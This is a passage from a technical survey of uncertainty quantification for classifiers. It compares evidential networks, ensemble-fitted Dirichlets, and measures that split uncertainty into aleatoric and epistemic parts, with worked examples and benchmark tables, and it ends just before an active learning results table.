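The developer can also keep the ensemble and skip the evidential network. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification*, train up to 50 ordinary classifiers and fit a separate Dirichlet distribution to their predictions for each input. If the predicted probabilities of class k have mean m_k and variance v_k, the formula for the Dirichlet variance gives one estimate of the concentration:

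S_k = m_k(1 − m_k)/v_k − 1.

They average these estimates over the classes to get S, leaving out any that are infinite or negative, and set α_k = m_k·S.

The spread now measures actual disagreement, so this repair also avoids the objection about labels. It still has the ensemble's limitations, including the possibility that all members make the same mistake. The averaging step adds another problem. Suppose half the classifiers predict about (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the other half about (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), and the second probability varies with a standard deviation of 0.01. The first and third classes give estimates of about 1.7, but the second gives 1,599, so the average is about 534. Because the classifiers' agreement on the second class raises the average so much, the fitted Dirichlet understates their disagreement about the other two. Its standard deviation for the first class is 0.02, while that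 of the classifiers' predictions is 0.3.

Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki also tried refining each fit by maximum likelihood. This slightly improved accuracy for very small ensembles, but log loss usually stayed the same or got worse. The first fit reproduces the ensemble's mean exactly, but the refined fit can move away from it because real predictions do not follow a Dirichlet distribution.

The test used DermaMNIST, a collection of skin images in seven classes. Each model ranked the images by total variance and abstained on the most uncertain ones, using a threshold chosen on separate images to keep errors near 10%.

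| Method | Networks | Accuracy on all 1,002 images | Images kept | Accuracy on kept images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential, expected log loss | 1 | 76.1% | 634 | 91.3% |
| Evidential, squared loss with exponential outputs | 1 | 75.2% | 559 | 91.4% |
| Dirichlet fitted to an ensemble | 50 | 79.7% | 701 | 89.9% |

The ensemble kept more images at a similar error rate, but it used 50 networks instead of one. The fitted Dirichlet has the same mean as the ensemble, so the ensemble's higher accuracy on the full set comes from averaging predictions and would be the same without the Dirichlet. Results also vary a great deal between training runs. When Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki trained 50 ordinary classifiers on a medical dataset, the share of images each could keep at 10% error ranged from 56% to 69%. The gap between the two evidential networks is much smaller than that spread.

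### New penalties and activations

Evidential networks can also stop learning. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (Pandey, Choi and Yu, 2025) traces this weakness to the function that turns raw scores into evidence. With ReLU, any negative score gives zero evidence, so a small change in the score makes no difference. If all the scores for a training example are negative, the example has no influence on the weights, even when the network misclassifies it. Smoother functions such as the exponential have a milder form of the same problem, because their slopes approach zero as the evidence does.

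The effect appeared in training on just four handwritten digits. An ordinary network quickly learned all four, but an evidential network with ReLU learned two, gave the others almost no evidence, and was still at 50% accuracy after 100 training steps. The penalty on misleading evidence can worsen the problem by pushing more examples into the region where learning stops.

Pandey and colleagues add a term that applies whenever the raw score o_y of the correct class is negative:

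−(K/S)·o_y.

The factor K/S is the vacuity, which they treat as a fixed weight. The term therefore pushes the correct score up most strongly when there is no evidence, and the push weakens as evidence builds up. They also propose a new activation function that is exponential for negative scores and linear for positive ones. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | ReLU | Exponential | Exponential with the new term |
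|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 19.5 | 95.2 | 95.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 55.5 | 75.8 | 76.0 |
| TinyImageNet | 33.1 | 90.0 | 90.6 |

Most of the improvement comes from dropping ReLU. The new term helps more when the penalty on misleading evidence is strong. On CIFAR-100, with that penalty at full weight, the term raised accuracy from 34% to about 70%.

The network without the term nevertheless had the better calibration score, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 1.6%, compared with 26.4%. Its accuracy and confidence were both very low, so they roughly matched. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki report an even clearer case, in which an evidential network collapsed to 1% accuracy on CIFAR-100, the level of random guessing, while its average concentration grew to about ten million. Its calibration error was 0.25%, compared with 7.5% for a network that had trained successfully.

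Pandey and colleagues describe their work as separate from the debate over what evidential uncertainty means, and it does not address that problem. Their main loss is the log loss of the mean prediction, and the added terms also depend on one label at a time. The same output therefore minimizes the loss for ten examples as for 10,000 with the same label frequencies. The new term also works against an original aim of evidential learning, letting the evidence shrink to zero for examples that the network cannot classify.

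The vacuity from such a network can still be a useful signal. Pandey and colleagues adapted CodeFormer, a model that restores damaged face images by choosing from 1,024 stored codes. Where vacuity was high, they blended the ten codes with the highest belief instead of using only the top one. This cut the mean squared error from 456 to 404. The original model's error was 447.

### Mixtures of Dirichlets

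Another group of repairs makes the network's output more flexible. In Yoon and Kim's flexible mixture of 2025, every Dirichlet component adds the same extra amount to its own class. Yoon and Kim's *Courtroom Analogy* (2026) lets that amount differ between classes, and compares the components to advocates who have all seen the same evidence but argue for different verdicts. Component k has parameters α, with an extra τ_k for class k, and a weight ω_k. With K classes, the network outputs 3K values, and the mean and variance still have exact formulas.

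The table gives accuracy and the area under the precision–recall curve for separating familiar photographs from house numbers, both in percent. Re-EDL is a 2025 variant that drops some nonessential assumptions of the original method.

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 detection | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 90.2 | 78.4 | 65.9 | 71.8 |
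| Original evidential network | 88.5 | 82.3 | 45.9 | 56.2 |
| Re-EDL | 90.1 | 89.9 | 64.5 | 68.4 |
| Flexible mixture, 2025 | 91.2 | 91.2 | 69.4 | 75.4 |
| Courtroom mixture, 2026 | 92.5 | 91.6 | 75.9 | 77.9 |

Yoon and Kim took the other methods' scores from earlier papers, so differences in training may explain part of the gain. Pandey and colleagues used the same type of network with a single Dirichlet and exponential outputs, and reached 75.8% accuracy on CIFAR-100. The courtroom mixture's advantage was larger when some classes were rare. On a version of CIFAR-10 where the rarest class had a hundredth as many examples as the most common, the mixture was 71.5% accurate, against 66.3% for the next best method, and its detection score for house numbers was 72.1, against 62.6.

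A more flexible distribution can represent more kinds of uncertainty, but the loss must still favor the right one. Yoon and Kim's loss has three terms: the squared error of the mean prediction, the squared error of the mixture weights, and a divergence that depends only on the differences between the extra amounts τ_k. Suppose two classes are equally common for some input. An even mixture of Beta(501, 500) and Beta(500, 501) puts the probability of each class very close to 1/2, with a standard deviation of 0.016. An even mixture of Beta(1001, 1) and Beta(1, 1001) puts it almost certainly close to 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.499. Both solutions have a mean of 1/2, equal weights and equal extra amounts, so their losses are identical for every label, and both reach the minimum.

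Yoon and Kim acknowledge that labels alone do not determine the spread. They describe it as a "structured, model-induced uncertainty signal", which comes from the network's design rather than from direct training on epistemic uncertainty. As a next step, they suggest guiding the spread with an ensemble or a Bayesian model, which would give the network examples of disagreement to learn from.

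## Splitting total uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts

A second-order distribution over ten classes holds more detail than a doctor can use when deciding whether to trust a prediction. Developers therefore reduce Q to three numbers, for total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Most of them build all three from Shannon entropy, which for a vector θ is

H(θ) = −Σ_k θ_k·log₂ θ_k.

With two classes, entropy runs from 0 bits when one class is certain to 1 bit when both are equally likely.

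### Three coins with the same total

Suppose three forecasters each hold a different coin, and each gives heads a mean probability of 1/2. The first knows that her coin is fair, so her Q is a point mass at (0.5, 0.5). The second knows nothing about his coin, so his Q is Beta(1, 1). The third knows that her coin has either two heads or two tails, so her Q puts half its mass on each corner of the simplex.

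The mean prediction has an entropy of 1 bit in all three cases. For the fair coin, the whole bit is aleatoric, because there is nothing left to learn about the coin. For the coin with two identical sides, the whole bit is epistemic, because one look at the coin would reveal the result of every toss. For Beta(1, 1), 0.72 bits are aleatoric and 0.28 bits are epistemic.

If a classifier returns only the vector (0.5, 0.5), its total uncertainty is 1 bit, but the vector doesn't show how much of that is aleatoric and how much is epistemic. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) assigns such a classifier an epistemic uncertainty of 0, because a single vector includes no uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. The full 1 bit then counts as aleatoric, even for an input unlike anything in the training data.

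### The entropy split

The split follows from the definition of the mean prediction. Since m_k is the average of θ_k under Q,

H(m) = −Σ_k m_k·log₂ m_k = −E_Q[Σ_k θ_k·log₂ m_k].

Replacing log₂ m_k with log₂ θ_k − log₂(θ_k/m_k) gives

H(m) = E_Q[H(θ)] + E_Q[Σ_k θ_k·log₂(θ_k/m_k)].

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the candidate vectors and serves as the aleatoric part. The last term is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of θ from the mean. It equals the mutual information between θ and the label and serves as the epistemic part.

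For an ensemble of two networks that predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the mean prediction is (0.5, 0.5) and the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each network's prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the average entropy is also 0.47 bits. The remaining 0.53 bits come from the disagreement between the networks.

Mutual information, the epistemic part, is also the expected reduction in log loss from learning the true class probabilities θ. A forecaster who knows only Q does best by reporting m, with an expected loss of H(m). One who learns θ before reporting has an expected loss of E_Q[H(θ)]. For the coin with 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the reduction is only about 0.0007 bits.

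If Q is a Dirichlet distribution, the average entropy in nats is exactly ψ(S+1) − Σ_k m_k·ψ(α_k+1), where ψ is the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. Dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits. Dir(1, 1, 1) has a total uncertainty of 1.58 bits, of which 0.38 are epistemic. Dir(20, 20, 20) has the same total, but only 0.02 bits are epistemic. Dir(18, 1, 1) has a total of 0.57 bits, of which 0.06 are epistemic.

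When the epistemic part is estimated from a finite sample of probability vectors, it cannot exceed the logarithm of the sample size, and a small sample tends to give too low a value. Wimmer and colleagues give an extreme example, a Laplace approximation trained on 1% of the MNIST digits. On a scale where 1 is the maximum, its average epistemic uncertainty was 0.58 with five vectors and 0.77 with ten. The aleatoric part was 0.009 in both cases.

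*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) traces the popularity of this split to work by Yarin Gal and co-authors in 2016 and 2017. Neil Houlsby and co-authors had already used the mutual information in 2011 to choose which examples to label next, a method they called BALD.

### What the three numbers should do

Wimmer and colleagues test the entropy split against a list of axioms:

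- None of the three measures is ever negative.
- Epistemic uncertainty is zero when Q is a point mass.
- The uniform axiom: epistemic and total uncertainty are highest when Q is uniform over the simplex.
- The spread axiom: spreading Q out without moving its mean raises epistemic and total uncertainty. A weak version requires only that neither falls.
- The centre axiom: moving Q towards the centre of the simplex without changing its shape raises aleatoric and total uncertainty.
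- The shift axiom: moving Q in any direction without changing its shape leaves epistemic uncertainty the same.

Sale and colleagues add two more requirements in their paper on label-wise measures. Aleatoric uncertainty should be zero when Q puts all its mass on the corners. If one divides the classes into two groups, each measure's value for all the classes should be at most the sum of its values for the two groups.

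#### Objections to the entropy split

Total uncertainty depends on Q only through its mean, so it ignores Q's spread. Wimmer and colleagues find it odd that someone who knows nothing about a coin gets the same total as someone who knows that its two sides are identical but not which face they show, though they grant that both people are equally unsure about the next toss.

Another objection is that the average entropy is only an estimate of the true aleatoric uncertainty. For the Beta(1, 1) coin, the estimate is 0.72 bits, but the coin's true entropy could be anywhere from 0 to 1 bit. The estimate can be above or below the true value, and it changes as the forecaster learns, even though the coin's entropy stays the same.

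Mutual information fails the uniform axiom, since it is 0.28 bits for a uniform Q and 1 bit for equal masses on the corners. It also fails the shift axiom, since it changes when a distribution shifts without changing shape. It is 0.039 bits for the uniform distribution on [0.3, 0.7], 0.043 for the one on [0.45, 0.85], and 0.068 for the one on [0.6, 1]. Wimmer and colleagues give 0.08 for [0.45, 0.85], which overstates the change but doesn't affect the conclusion.

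Their claim that mutual information also breaks the spread axiom is wrong. Their example replaces equal masses at 0.45 and 0.95 with the uniform distribution on [0, 1], which moves the mean from 0.7 to 0.5, so the axiom does not apply. Mutual information also rises in this example, from 0.24 to 0.28. Sale and colleagues later proved that any spread with a fixed mean raises mutual information. It rises because H(m) stays the same while the average entropy falls, since entropy is concave. Toure and Stephens repeated the incorrect claim in 2026.

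The last objection is to treating total uncertainty as the sum of the two parts. Before a learner has seen any data, total and epistemic uncertainty should arguably both be at their maximum. If they share a scale, subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty leaves no aleatoric uncertainty, even though the coin may well be fair. Wimmer and colleagues suggest reading the difference as a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty.

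#### Whether a uniform Q should score highest

The uniform axiom conflicts with the strict spread axiom. Suppose Q is uniform and we replace each vector θ with a random corner, choosing the corner of class k with probability θ_k. The corners that replace θ average to θ, so this spreads Q without moving its mean, and it puts equal mass on each corner. The strict spread axiom therefore requires more epistemic uncertainty for the corner distribution than for the uniform one, which the uniform axiom forbids. Under the weak spread axiom, both axioms can hold only if the two distributions get the same score, but Wimmer and colleagues want to treat a forecaster with the corner distribution as better informed.

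The conflict arises because epistemic uncertainty can mean either ignorance about θ or how much knowing θ would improve predictions. Someone with a uniform Q may be more ignorant, but learning θ would often tell them only that the coin is close to fair. Someone who knows that the coin has two identical sides could predict every toss after learning whether those sides are heads or tails. Wimmer and colleagues describe mutual information as "more a measure of divergence or conflict than of ignorance".

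One measure of ignorance is the differential entropy of Q, which extends entropy to densities and which Malinin and Gales used to detect unfamiliar images. It is highest for the uniform distribution, but for a coin that maximum is 0, so every other density gets a negative score. It is minus infinity for both the fair coin and the coin with two identical sides, and it depends on whether we describe the coin by θ or θ². It therefore seems better to give up the uniform axiom for epistemic uncertainty. *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Bengs and colleagues, 2024) gives it up and instead requires that, among distributions with no aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty be highest for the one with equal masses on the corners.

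### Measures built from a loss

Sale and colleagues derive the three numbers from the loss that a forecaster faces. Let L(r, θ) be the expected loss of reporting r when the true probabilities are θ. Then

total = min_r E_Q[L(r, θ)],
aleatoric = E_Q[min_r L(r, θ)],

and the epistemic part is the difference. The total is the loss that even the best report cannot avoid while θ is unknown, and the aleatoric part is the loss that would remain after learning θ. This gives addition a justification that the entropy formula alone does not. The two parts sum to the total because the epistemic part is, by definition, the saving from learning θ.

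Any proper scoring rule can supply L. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) builds measures this way from the standard division of an expected loss into an entropy and a divergence. Log loss gives the entropy split. Squared loss, applied to each class separately, gives

m_k(1 − m_k) = E_Q[θ_k(1 − θ_k)] + Var_Q(θ_k).

The left side is the variance of a 0-or-1 variable that records whether the label is k. Summing the equation over the classes gives overall measures of total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. For Beta(1, 1), the total of 0.5 splits into 0.33 aleatoric and 0.17 epistemic. For the two networks that predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the same total splits into 0.18 aleatoric and 0.32 epistemic.

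The variance measures meet the shift axiom, because shifting a distribution does not change its variance. Other smooth losses generally cannot. When Q is narrow, the epistemic part is roughly proportional to its variance times the curvature of the lowest achievable loss at the mean, and only squared loss has the same curvature everywhere. The variance measures also meet the centre axiom and both of the added axioms. Only the epistemic part meets the spread axiom in its strict form. Sale and colleagues say that all the variance measures do, but their proof shows that the total stays the same.

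Measuring uncertainty separately for each class can guide data collection. Sale and colleagues trained an ensemble to recognise melanoma, lymphoma and lung cancer on body scans. For one patient with several tumours, epistemic uncertainty was negligible for melanoma but high for the other two diseases. They suggest asking an expert to label more examples of those two classes, which an overall uncertainty score could not have identified.

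*Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) derives the measures for three common losses, including one based on confidence, the probability of the most likely class. If the loss is 1 for every wrong label, the total uncertainty is 1 − max_k m_k and the aleatoric part is 1 − E_Q[max_k θ_k]. For Beta(1, 1) these are 0.5 and 0.25. The difference, 0.25, is the value of the earlier referral to a specialist who knows θ.

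This epistemic part can be zero even when the models disagree. If half of them assign "cat" a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.7, they all predict "cat", and learning which half is right would not change the predicted label. It would change the log loss, though, and a doctor who treats a disease only when its probability exceeds 0.8 would need to know whether 0.9 or 0.7 is right. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) therefore lets the choice of loss depend on the task.

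### Distances to the nearest certain case

In their distance paper, Sale and colleagues measure each kind of uncertainty by how far Q must move to remove it. Total uncertainty is the distance from Q to the nearest point mass on a corner of the simplex, where the label is certain. Aleatoric uncertainty is the distance to the nearest mixture of point masses on corners, and epistemic uncertainty is the distance to the nearest point mass anywhere in the simplex.

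They use the Wasserstein distance, which multiplies each bit of probability by how far it has to travel and adds up the results for the cheapest way of moving it all. The distance between two vectors is half the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. The measures then become

total = 1 − max_k m_k,
aleatoric = 1 − E_Q[max_k θ_k],
epistemic = ½·min_q E_Q[Σ_k |θ_k − q_k|].

The total and the aleatoric part are the same as in the confidence-based measures, but the epistemic part is above zero even when the disagreement doesn't change the chosen label. In the example with 0.9 and 0.7, the epistemic part is 0.1. The total and the aleatoric part are both 0.2, so the two parts sum to 0.3, which is more than the total.

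Sale and colleagues state that these measures meet all nine axioms on their list. The shift axiom holds, but the proof of the spread axiom establishes only the weak version, and the strict version fails. For example, if Q has equal masses at 0.1 and 0.9, splitting the mass at 0.9 evenly between 0.8 and 1 widens Q around the same mean but leaves the epistemic part at 0.4. The final axiom requires the total uncertainty for two independent groups of classes to equal the sum of the groups' totals. They justify it only by noting that the total depends on the mean, but the formula in their proof of the previous axiom gives the smaller of the two totals instead of their sum.

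### Comparing models in pairs

The entropy split compares each candidate vector with the mean prediction. Kajetan Schweighofer and co-authors proposed in 2023 to compare the candidates with one another instead, so that nobody has to assume that the average model is the true one. As Sale and colleagues present it, the method draws two vectors θ and θ′ independently from Q and sets

total = E[−Σ_k θ_k·log₂ θ′_k],
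epistemic = E[KL(θ ‖ θ′)].

The aleatoric part is still the average entropy. The epistemic part equals the mutual information plus the average divergence of the mean from θ′, so it is never smaller than the mutual information.

The next table compares the measures for distributions with mean (0.5, 0.5). Each cell gives the total, the aleatoric part and the epistemic part. The measures based on confidence have the same values here as the distances.

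| Distribution of the probability of heads | Entropy, bits | Label-wise variance | Distance | Pairwise, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass at 0.5 | 1 / 1 / 0 | 0.5 / 0.5 / 0 | 0.5 / 0.5 / 0 | 1 / 1 / 0 |
| Beta(1, 1) | 1 / 0.72 / 0.28 | 0.5 / 0.33 / 0.17 | 0.5 / 0.25 / 0.25 | 1.44 / 0.72 / 0.72 |
| Half at 0.1, half at 0.9 | 1 / 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.5 / 0.18 / 0.32 | 0.5 / 0.10 / 0.40 | 1.74 / 0.47 / 1.27 |
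| Half at 0, half at 1 | 1 / 0 / 1 | 0.5 / 0 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0 / 0.5 | ∞ / 0 / ∞ |

All four epistemic measures rank the distributions in the same order. Of the measures of total uncertainty, only the pairwise total changes with the spread, which answers the first objection to the entropy split. It also satisfies the strict spread axiom as long as it is finite, because the negative logarithm is convex.

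Sale and colleagues object that the pairwise measures have no upper limit. The score can become infinite if one model gives a class probability 0 and another gives it a positive probability. The pairwise total is also hard to interpret as uncertainty about the label, since with two classes, a forecaster can always keep its expected log loss at or below 1 bit.

### Splitting the epistemic part by class

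An epistemic score of 0.3 bits could mean that the models disagree about two harmless conditions, or about a harmless one and a dangerous one. Toure and Stephens divide the mutual information among the classes to tell these cases apart. They approximate the entropy near the mean by a quadratic function. Its curvature in the direction of class k is −1/m_k, and there are no terms that mix two classes, so each class contributes separately:

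C_k = Var_Q(θ_k)/(2·m_k).

The scores are in nats, and their sum approximates the mutual information. Suppose half the models predict (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for cat, dog and fox, and the other half predict (0.1, 0.2, 0.7). The scores for cat and fox are 0.11 each, and the score for dog is 0 because every model gives dog the same probability. The sum is 0.225 nats, while the exact mutual information is 0.253 nats. The approximation gets worse as the models disagree more. When half the models are certain of one class and the other half are certain of another, it gives 0.72 bits instead of 1.

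Toure and Stephens divide by the mean to correct what they call boundary suppression. The variance of θ_k cannot exceed m_k(1 − m_k), so for a class with a mean of 0.01 it is at most 0.0099, however strongly the models disagree. Suppose one model in ten gives a rare disease a probability of 0.1 and the others give it 0. The variance is 0.0009, the same as when half the models give a common disease a probability of 0.47 and the other half give it 0.53. C_k is 0.045 for the rare disease and 0.0009 for the common one.

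However, the correction goes too far in this example. Mutual information also divides exactly by class, into shares of E_Q[θ_k·ln(θ_k/m_k)]. The exact share for the rare disease is 0.023, half of what C_k gives. If one model in a hundred gives the disease a probability of 1 and the rest give it 0, C_k is more than ten times too large. Toure and Stephens note that the approximation can fail near the boundary, and they provide a check based on the skewness of the predictions. They treat the approximation as unreliable when this value is above 0.3, and in the first rare-disease example it is 2.7. The score can therefore flag a rare class, but it is least accurate as a share of the total in the cases that motivated it.

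They tested the scores on nearly 40,000 retinal photographs, which they sorted into four grades of diabetic eye disease. Two grades require treatment. Referring patients by the scores for these two grades, rather than by mutual information, lowered the risk of missing treatable disease among the remaining patients by 34.7%. Some of this advantage comes from information about which grades are dangerous, which plain mutual information leaves out.

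For a network that outputs a Dirichlet distribution, the formula simplifies to C_k = (1 − m_k)/(2(S + 1)). The scores add up to (K − 1)/(2(S + 1)), which depends only on the concentration and the number of classes, much like vacuity. How this total is divided among the classes depends only on the mean prediction, so it cannot show which classes the evidence leaves open. The scores are more useful for an ensemble or a Bayesian network, whose predictions can vary by different amounts for different classes.

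The next table shows which of the three disputed axioms each epistemic measure satisfies. All the measures are non-negative and equal 0 for a point mass.

| Epistemic measure | Highest for a uniform Q | Rises when Q spreads around its mean | Unchanged when Q shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | No | Yes | No |
| Label-wise variance | No | Yes | Yes |
| Based on confidence | No | Never falls, may stay the same | No |
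| Distance to a point mass | No | Never falls, may stay the same | Yes |
| Pairwise divergence | No | Yes, while finite | No |
| Sum of the C_k | No | Yes | No |

Label-wise variance does best in this table, but the shift axiom is not obviously desirable. A change in a disease's probability from 0.01 to 0.03 can matter more than a change from 0.50 to 0.52, which is why Toure and Stephens deliberately give up the axiom. The choice of measure may matter little for ranking inputs. When Sale and colleagues used an ensemble trained on pictures of clothing to recognise digits as unfamiliar, variance scored 88.2% and mutual information 89.5%, where guessing would give 50%.

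### Starting from the decision

Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that no formula can fix the division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, because researchers use the two words for too many things. "Aleatoric" may refer to the randomness of the training labels, the randomness of the test labels, the average entropy E_Q[H(θ)], or the entropy that would remain in the model's predictions after unlimited data. These can differ widely. In the earlier example of a disease that depends on a gene, a model without the gene as an input settles on a probability of 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit, but the entropy among patients with the same version of the gene is 0.47 bits.

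"Epistemic" is just as ambiguous. It may mean the entropy of the model's parameters, the mutual information, or the amount by which unlimited data would reduce the entropy of the prediction. Bickford Smith and colleagues regard the mutual information as an estimate of this reduction, and often a poor one. If a coin lands heads on its first eight tosses, a flat prior gives a Beta(9, 1) posterior, with a mean of 0.9. The total entropy is 0.47 bits and the mutual information is 0.06 bits, so the entropy is expected to fall to about 0.41 bits with unlimited further tosses. If the true chance of heads is 0.7, those tosses will instead raise it to 0.88 bits.

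Simulations confirmed the problem in simple models that allow exact Bayesian updating and are guaranteed to converge to the truth. The estimates could be far off when the models had few observations, because a model fitted to little data simulates future data badly. The errors shrank as data accumulated.

Their alternative defines uncertainty as the expected loss of the best action under one's current beliefs, which gives entropy for log loss and variance for squared loss. The reducible part is how much this loss is expected to fall after collecting more data. To calculate it, one has to specify the loss, how the model learns, and where the data will come from.

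In the earlier example of calling the next toss of the Beta(1, 1) coin, the reducible part is 0.17 with one practice toss and 0.25 with unlimited practice tosses. Bickford Smith and colleagues recommend working with realistic amounts of data, since data is always finite.

They also have to explain why mutual information works well for choosing which examples to label. In their experiments, choosing examples by mutual information led to better models than choosing by total entropy, although total entropy was the better estimate of the long-run reduction. They suggest that mutual information more closely measures how much the next label will reveal about the model's parameters, and that this short-run gain matters more when labels arrive a few at a time.

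#### Replies

Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, accept that measures should come from a loss, but keep the two-way split. They draw a label from one of the candidate vectors and use it to score the true vector p. The expected loss then has three parts, which for log loss are

−Σ_k m_k·log₂ p_k = KL(m ‖ p) + mutual information + E_Q[H(θ)].

For the two networks that predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), with a true vector of (0.8, 0.2), this is 1.32 = 0.32 + 0.53 + 0.47. The first term measures how far the mean prediction is from the truth, and nobody can calculate it from the model alone. The second and third terms are the epistemic and aleatoric parts. Squared loss gives the variance split in the same way.

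On this view, the different measures do not conflict, and axioms are unnecessary once the developer has chosen a loss. This explains where the formulas come from, but it doesn't fully answer Bickford Smith and colleagues, because the mutual information in the equation is the same number as before and is no better at predicting the effect of more data.

Alamri and colleagues also show that whether uncertainty counts as "epistemic" depends on what the developer plans to deploy. If the developer will pick one of the two networks at random, the 0.53 bits of disagreement reflect uncertainty about which network users will get. If the developer deploys the average of the two, the full bit is the entropy of a single predictor's output, which most people would call aleatoric. The expected loss is the same in both cases. When Alamri and colleagues average over possible training sets and compare the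 ensemble with its individual members, the same disagreement has a minus sign and counts as useful diversity.

They cite a 2026 paper by Sale and co-authors that defends the two-way division and attributes its problems to the limits of current mathematics. The deployment example is compatible with that defence. Averaging two networks leaves open which of them is right about a patient, and further labels could still settle it. A hospital that can order another test therefore has a reason to keep the 0.53 bits separate, even if it deploys only the average. A system that must act at once on the average prediction needs only the total uncertainty.

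## Testing whether the reported spread can be trusted

A hospital that orders extra tests when the epistemic score is high needs to know whether the score is right. With enough patient outcomes, the hospital can check whether the predicted probabilities were accurate, but no observation reveals the distribution Q that the network should have reported. Researchers therefore test the spread indirectly, mostly by measuring how much it helps with a task.

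### Three ranking tasks

In selective prediction, the classifier abstains on the inputs with the highest uncertainty, and the tester measures its accuracy on the rest. The score is the area under the curve of this accuracy against the abstention rate. This area also depends on the classifier's overall accuracy. A classifier that is right 80% of the time scores 0.80 if it abstains at random and 0.979 if it abstains on all its errors first. At 75% accuracy, the best possible score is 0.966.

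The second task, detecting unfamiliar inputs, measures how often an input from outside the training population gets a higher epistemic score than a familiar one. It assumes that unfamiliar inputs should get high epistemic scores. A cartoon cat looks unlike any photograph in the training set, but if every plausible model recognises it, a low epistemic score is correct, even though the test counts it as a mistake. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, cite a similar argument that the task may be ill posed because high uncertainty is not the same as distance from the training data.

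Active learning starts from a small labelled set. In each round the learner selects inputs to be labelled and then retrains, and the score is its average accuracy over the rounds. Epistemic uncertainty seems the natural basis for choosing inputs, since it is the part of the uncertainty that more data can reduce.

All three tasks use only the order of the scores, so good results do not show that the variances are the right size. For example, the evidential method belief matching had some of the best detection scores in Shen and colleagues' comparison, even though its optimal spread does not depend on the sample size.

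Good detection does not require a second-order distribution. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) measured how far each image's features lay from those of the CIFAR-10 training classes. This detector scored 94.8 on average and an ensemble of five networks scored 88.3, where guessing would give 50. Part of the lead may come from training the detector's last stage on 5,000 pictures of house numbers, since one of the three test collections consisted of other house numbers.

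In selective prediction, testers usually rank inputs by total uncertainty, which normally depends only on the mean prediction, so the result can't show whether the spread is any good.

### The *probly* benchmark

In November 2026, Hofman and colleagues used their *probly* library to compare 23 methods with an ordinary network on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They used a pretrained ResNet-50 for every method and averaged the results of three runs. They ranked images by total uncertainty for selective prediction and by epistemic uncertainty for detection, using each method's own measures where possible.

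The table shows some of the results, multiplied by 100. "Similar" images show objects that are outside the 1,000 classes but easy to confuse with them, and "different" images show textures and wildlife. The credal wrapper takes the lowest and highest probability that any network in an ensemble gives each class, and keeps every probability vector within those limits.

| Method | Selective prediction | Detection, similar images | Detection, different images |
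|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 92.7 | 77.7 | 77.9 |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 93.5 | 78.3 | 82.0 |
| Credal wrapper on the same ten networks | 93.0 | 80.0 | 82.8 |
| Variational Bayesian network | 93.0 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 92.1 | 77.3 | 78.0 |
| Laplace approximation | 91.6 | 78.5 | 82.1 |
| Original evidential network | 90.7 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
| Posterior network | 87.9 | 54.7 | 56.4 |

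Only six of the 23 methods beat the ordinary network at selective prediction, and none by more than 0.8 points. The deep ensemble and the credal wrapper use the same trained networks, so they give the cleanest comparison between distributions and sets. The ensemble did slightly better at selective prediction and the wrapper slightly better at detection. Training several networks seems to matter more than whether one represents the differences between their predictions as a distribution or a set.

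The two evidential methods scored below the ordinary network in every column. The posterior network was the worst at detection, and the original evidential network came sixth from last on the different images. A bad spread cannot explain their selective prediction results, because Hofman and colleagues computed those scores from the mean prediction.

Lower accuracy probably explains much of it. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, had already tested 18 methods on ImageNet, tuning each one. The same two evidential methods were considerably better than the rest at giving wrong predictions higher uncertainty than right ones, but they lost this advantage in comparisons at similar accuracy. They also did worse at selective prediction because they made more errors.

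Tuning may account for some of the difference between the two studies. Hofman and colleagues generally took each method's settings from the paper that introduced it, and the original evidential papers dealt with much smaller problems. With 1,000 classes, an evidential network needs 8,990 units of evidence to give one class a mean probability of 0.9. But both evidential methods fell below the ordinary network on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, so the number of classes is not the whole explanation.

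Detection results also depend on the formula for epistemic uncertainty. Hofman and colleagues repeated the tests with measures based on squared loss and on the confidence in the top class. With dropout on CIFAR-10, mutual information scored 89.8 at detecting house numbers, the squared-loss measure 86.9, and the confidence-based measure 63.3. The confidence-based measure is exactly zero whenever all the sampled predictions have the same top class, as they do for most images, familiar or not. For selective prediction, the choice of formula usually mattered little.

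For users who need one method for all three tasks, Hofman and colleagues recommend deep ensembles. If only one network is practical, they suggest deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), which fits a density to the features of a single network. That advice looks doubtful for unfamiliar images that resemble the training classes. DDU scored 68.1 on them, well below the ordinary network, and it was also the worst method in Mucsányi and colleagues' detection test, which used corrupted ImageNet photographs.

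### Choosing which examples to label

Hofman and colleagues ran active learning on CIFAR-10 and two numerical datasets, one describing capital letters and one synthetic. They compared the methods with margin sampling, which selects the inputs whose two highest class probabilities are closest together and needs only an ordinary network. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the rounds.

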